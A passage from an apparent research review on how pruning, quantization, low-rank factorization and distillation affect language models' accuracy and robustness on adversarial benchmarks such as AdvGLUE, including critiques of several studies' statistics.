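| Wanda, 50% / 2:4 | 48.1 / 28.6 | 93.8 / 88.1 | 46.2 / 60.1 |
| SparseGPT, 50% / 2:4 | 50.6 / 35.3 | 93.3 / 95.2 | 79.5 / 54.0 |
| AWQ | 65.2 | 91.6 | 74.2 |
| GPTQ | 65.6 | 92.3 | 74.2 |
| SmoothQuant | 47.7 | 94.6 | 73.4 |
| Minitron, Depth / Width | 24.9 / 18.7 | 91.0 / 90.0 | 79.5 / 74.2 |

The largest losses were on ToolE, which tests whether a model recognises its limits and has little to do with altered text. Flipkart scores barely changed, possibly because TrustLLM's prompt includes the customer's rating, which nearly reveals the answer. Three of the four pruned models also lost 19 to 33 points on DDXPlus. That test has only 100 cases, which may be why Wanda's 2:4 model scored 14 points higher than the less restricted Wanda model.

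Qwen's scores varied less. Its compressed versions scored 44.8% to 61.0% on ToolE, where the original scored 53.5%, and 59.2% to 73.4% on DDXPlus, where the original scored 69.3%.

The published index overstates SmoothQuant's robustness because the three tests are weighted equally in its row, while ToolE has half the weight in the other rows. With the other rows' weights, SmoothQuant's index falls from 98 to about 94 for LLaMA and from 104 to about 101 for Qwen.

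### When a smaller drop means a worse model

*UNICOMP* leaves out low-rank factorization, which replaces a large weight matrix with the product of two thin ones. A rank-r factorization of an n × m matrix stores r(n + m) numbers instead of nm. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 1,024 halves the storage.

Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, tested low-rank factorization on AdvGLUE++, a benchmark introduced in *DecodingTrust* (2023) that extends AdvGLUE with attacks aimed at models that generate text, such as Alpaca. They measured how many points of accuracy a model loses when clean text is altered. Uncompressed Qwen-2.5-7B lost 21.9 points on SST-2, 63.4 on QQP and 23.7 on MNLI. After strong compression, it lost 0.0, 0.0 and 2.3. They conclude that low-rank factorization generally improves robustness.

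But a model that guesses also loses no accuracy, since the alterations can't make its guesses worse. Asante and colleagues report only the losses, not the clean accuracies, so readers can't rule out guessing, and other results suggest it. LLaMA-2-13B, compressed in the same way, did 3.2 points better on altered MNLI pairs than on clean ones. On a two-choice ethics test without worked examples, its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 12.8%. Even among uncompressed models, LLaMA-2-7B lost only 0.1 points on SST-2, while the larger LLaMA-2-13B lost 18.8.

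Asante and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect a real gain in robustness. Earlier work linked robustness to a low condition number, the ratio of the most to the least that a layer stretches its inputs. Low-rank factorization lowers this ratio by removing the directions that the layer stretches least. But it does not change the direction that the layer stretches most, which is the one an attacker would use in Barsbey and colleagues' theory.

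### Quantized code generators

*Smaller = Weaker?* compares 12 code-writing models, with 350 million to 33 billion parameters, before and after quantization. Each model had to write short Python programs that pass a set of tests. The problems came from two collections, HumanEval and MBPP, and the team altered the English part of each prompt in three ways:

- They changed up to five random letters to capitals.
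- They replaced some words with random synonyms from WordNet.
- They translated the text into German and back.

The comparison uses a ratio of losses:

R = (original model's loss in pass rate) / (quantized model's loss in pass rate)

The paper counts the quantized model as more robust if R is above 1. The quantized model was more robust in 65 of 126 comparisons (51.59%) and the original in 54 (42.86%), with 7 ties. If the comparisons were independent coin flips, this lead would be only about one standard deviation, so it is no real evidence that quantization helps. The comparisons are also not independent, because half of them reuse the same problems with stricter tests.

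The paper's conclusion gives a different figure, 59.72%, which matches the quantized models' win rate on MBPP alone (43 of 72 comparisons). On HumanEval, they won only 22 of 54. The team also suggests that quantization helps small models more than large ones, but the pattern varies between model families.

R can also exaggerate small differences. HumanEval has 164 problems, so an R of 5 could mean that the original model lost five problems and the quantized model lost one.

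The experiment measures sensitivity to random rewording. Nobody searched for prompts that fool a particular model, so the rewordings were neither direct nor transferred attacks. Some of them also changed the task. In one case, translation turned a request to check whether a tuple "has any none value" into a request to check whether it "has no value". According to the paper, the quantized model inferred the intended meaning from the test case in the prompt.

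The team also added random noise to the models' weights. At high noise levels, the quantized models generally kept more of their accuracy, but this may be an artefact of the software. According to the paper, the team added noise only to parameters that can have gradients. In PyTorch, the library the team used, integers can't have gradients, so the noise may have missed most of the quantized models' weights.

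### Which abilities fail first

In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026), Wang and Bagci damaged eight models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters in seven ways. Four of the methods were random, such as adding noise to weights or removing layers, and the other three were Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ. They tested the models on 16 short-answer tasks with ordinary text, so the study shows what compression weakens but does not measure resistance to attack.

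They found that the accuracy a model keeps on a task, after correcting for chance, roughly follows

c = exp(−n · h)

where h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of the task. Within a model, tasks failed in much the same order under compression as under random damage (a median correlation of 0.875).

The best predictor of that order was the answer margin, the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one. Fragility was roughly proportional to the inverse square of the margin, so a task with half the margin was about four times as fragile. If compression left 82% of a model's ability on one task, it would leave about 45% (0.82⁴) on a task with half the margin.

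Wang and Bagci found that small margins predicted the effects of compression for whole tasks, but barely predicted which individual facts a model lost (correlations of 0.09 to 0.13). The frequency of the answer in a large sample of training text was a better predictor (0.23 to 0.37), and facts with rare answers were lost first. The results for individual facts therefore give little support to the expectation that a compressed model will first change its answers on the small-margin sentences that an adversarial search produces.

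When Wang and Bagci required a model to write its answer twice in an exact template, the measured loss was at least twice the loss in correct content. A pruned model that names the right label in an unexpected form could lose AdvGLUE points in the same way. Of the 13 published rankings of fragile tasks that Wang and Bagci could recompute, nine shrank, vanished or reversed after they corrected for chance or compared tasks in one format.

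### Which BERT results recur

Compression harms performance on rare cases before common ones, as it did in Hooker and colleagues' image models. The pruning method also still matters. SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to preserve each layer's output, as the most robust method for highly sparse BERTs did, and it beat Wanda on AdvGLUE in all four comparisons.

The effects of quantization still vary from model to model. The order in which tasks failed under GPTQ was almost uncorrelated between models (0.095), while the correlation was more than 0.92 for the pruning methods Wanda and SparseGPT. A robustness result for one quantized model is therefore a poor predictor of another's robustness, as the results for CodeBERT and CodeGPT had already suggested.

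The large gain reported for 8-bit BERT does not recur in these larger models. SmoothQuant raised the AdvGLUE score by 3.9 points for LLaMA and 1.8 for Qwen, both within sampling error. This would be expected if BERT's gain came from how the attacks were run, but differences in the models and quantization methods could also explain it.

The evidence on distillation is mixed. Minitron-Width resembles DistilBERT, which kept most of BERT's clean accuracy but did worse on HANS. Low-Rank Clone shows the opposite pattern, keeping 90% of Qwen's MMLU accuracy and 99% of its AdvGLUE score. Neither Minitron-Width nor Low-Rank Clone was compared with a same-size control pruned in the same way and retrained on the same text without a teacher.

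None of these studies searched for text that fools the compressed model itself. As *MultiTrust* (2024) notes, AdvGLUE's altered sentences came from attacks on models like BERT, so the benchmark measures whether LLaMA still handles text that misled much older models. A search against the compressed model would test whether an attacker can find any text that misleads it. The two methods can give very different results, as they did for MORPH's CodeBERT student on clone detection.

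Howe and colleagues used GCG, a gradient-based attack, on classifiers with up to 12 billion parameters. Researchers could make the missing comparison by running GCG for the same number of steps against the original model and each compressed version. For the quantized versions, they should also try gradients computed as if there were no rounding, to rule out gradient masking.
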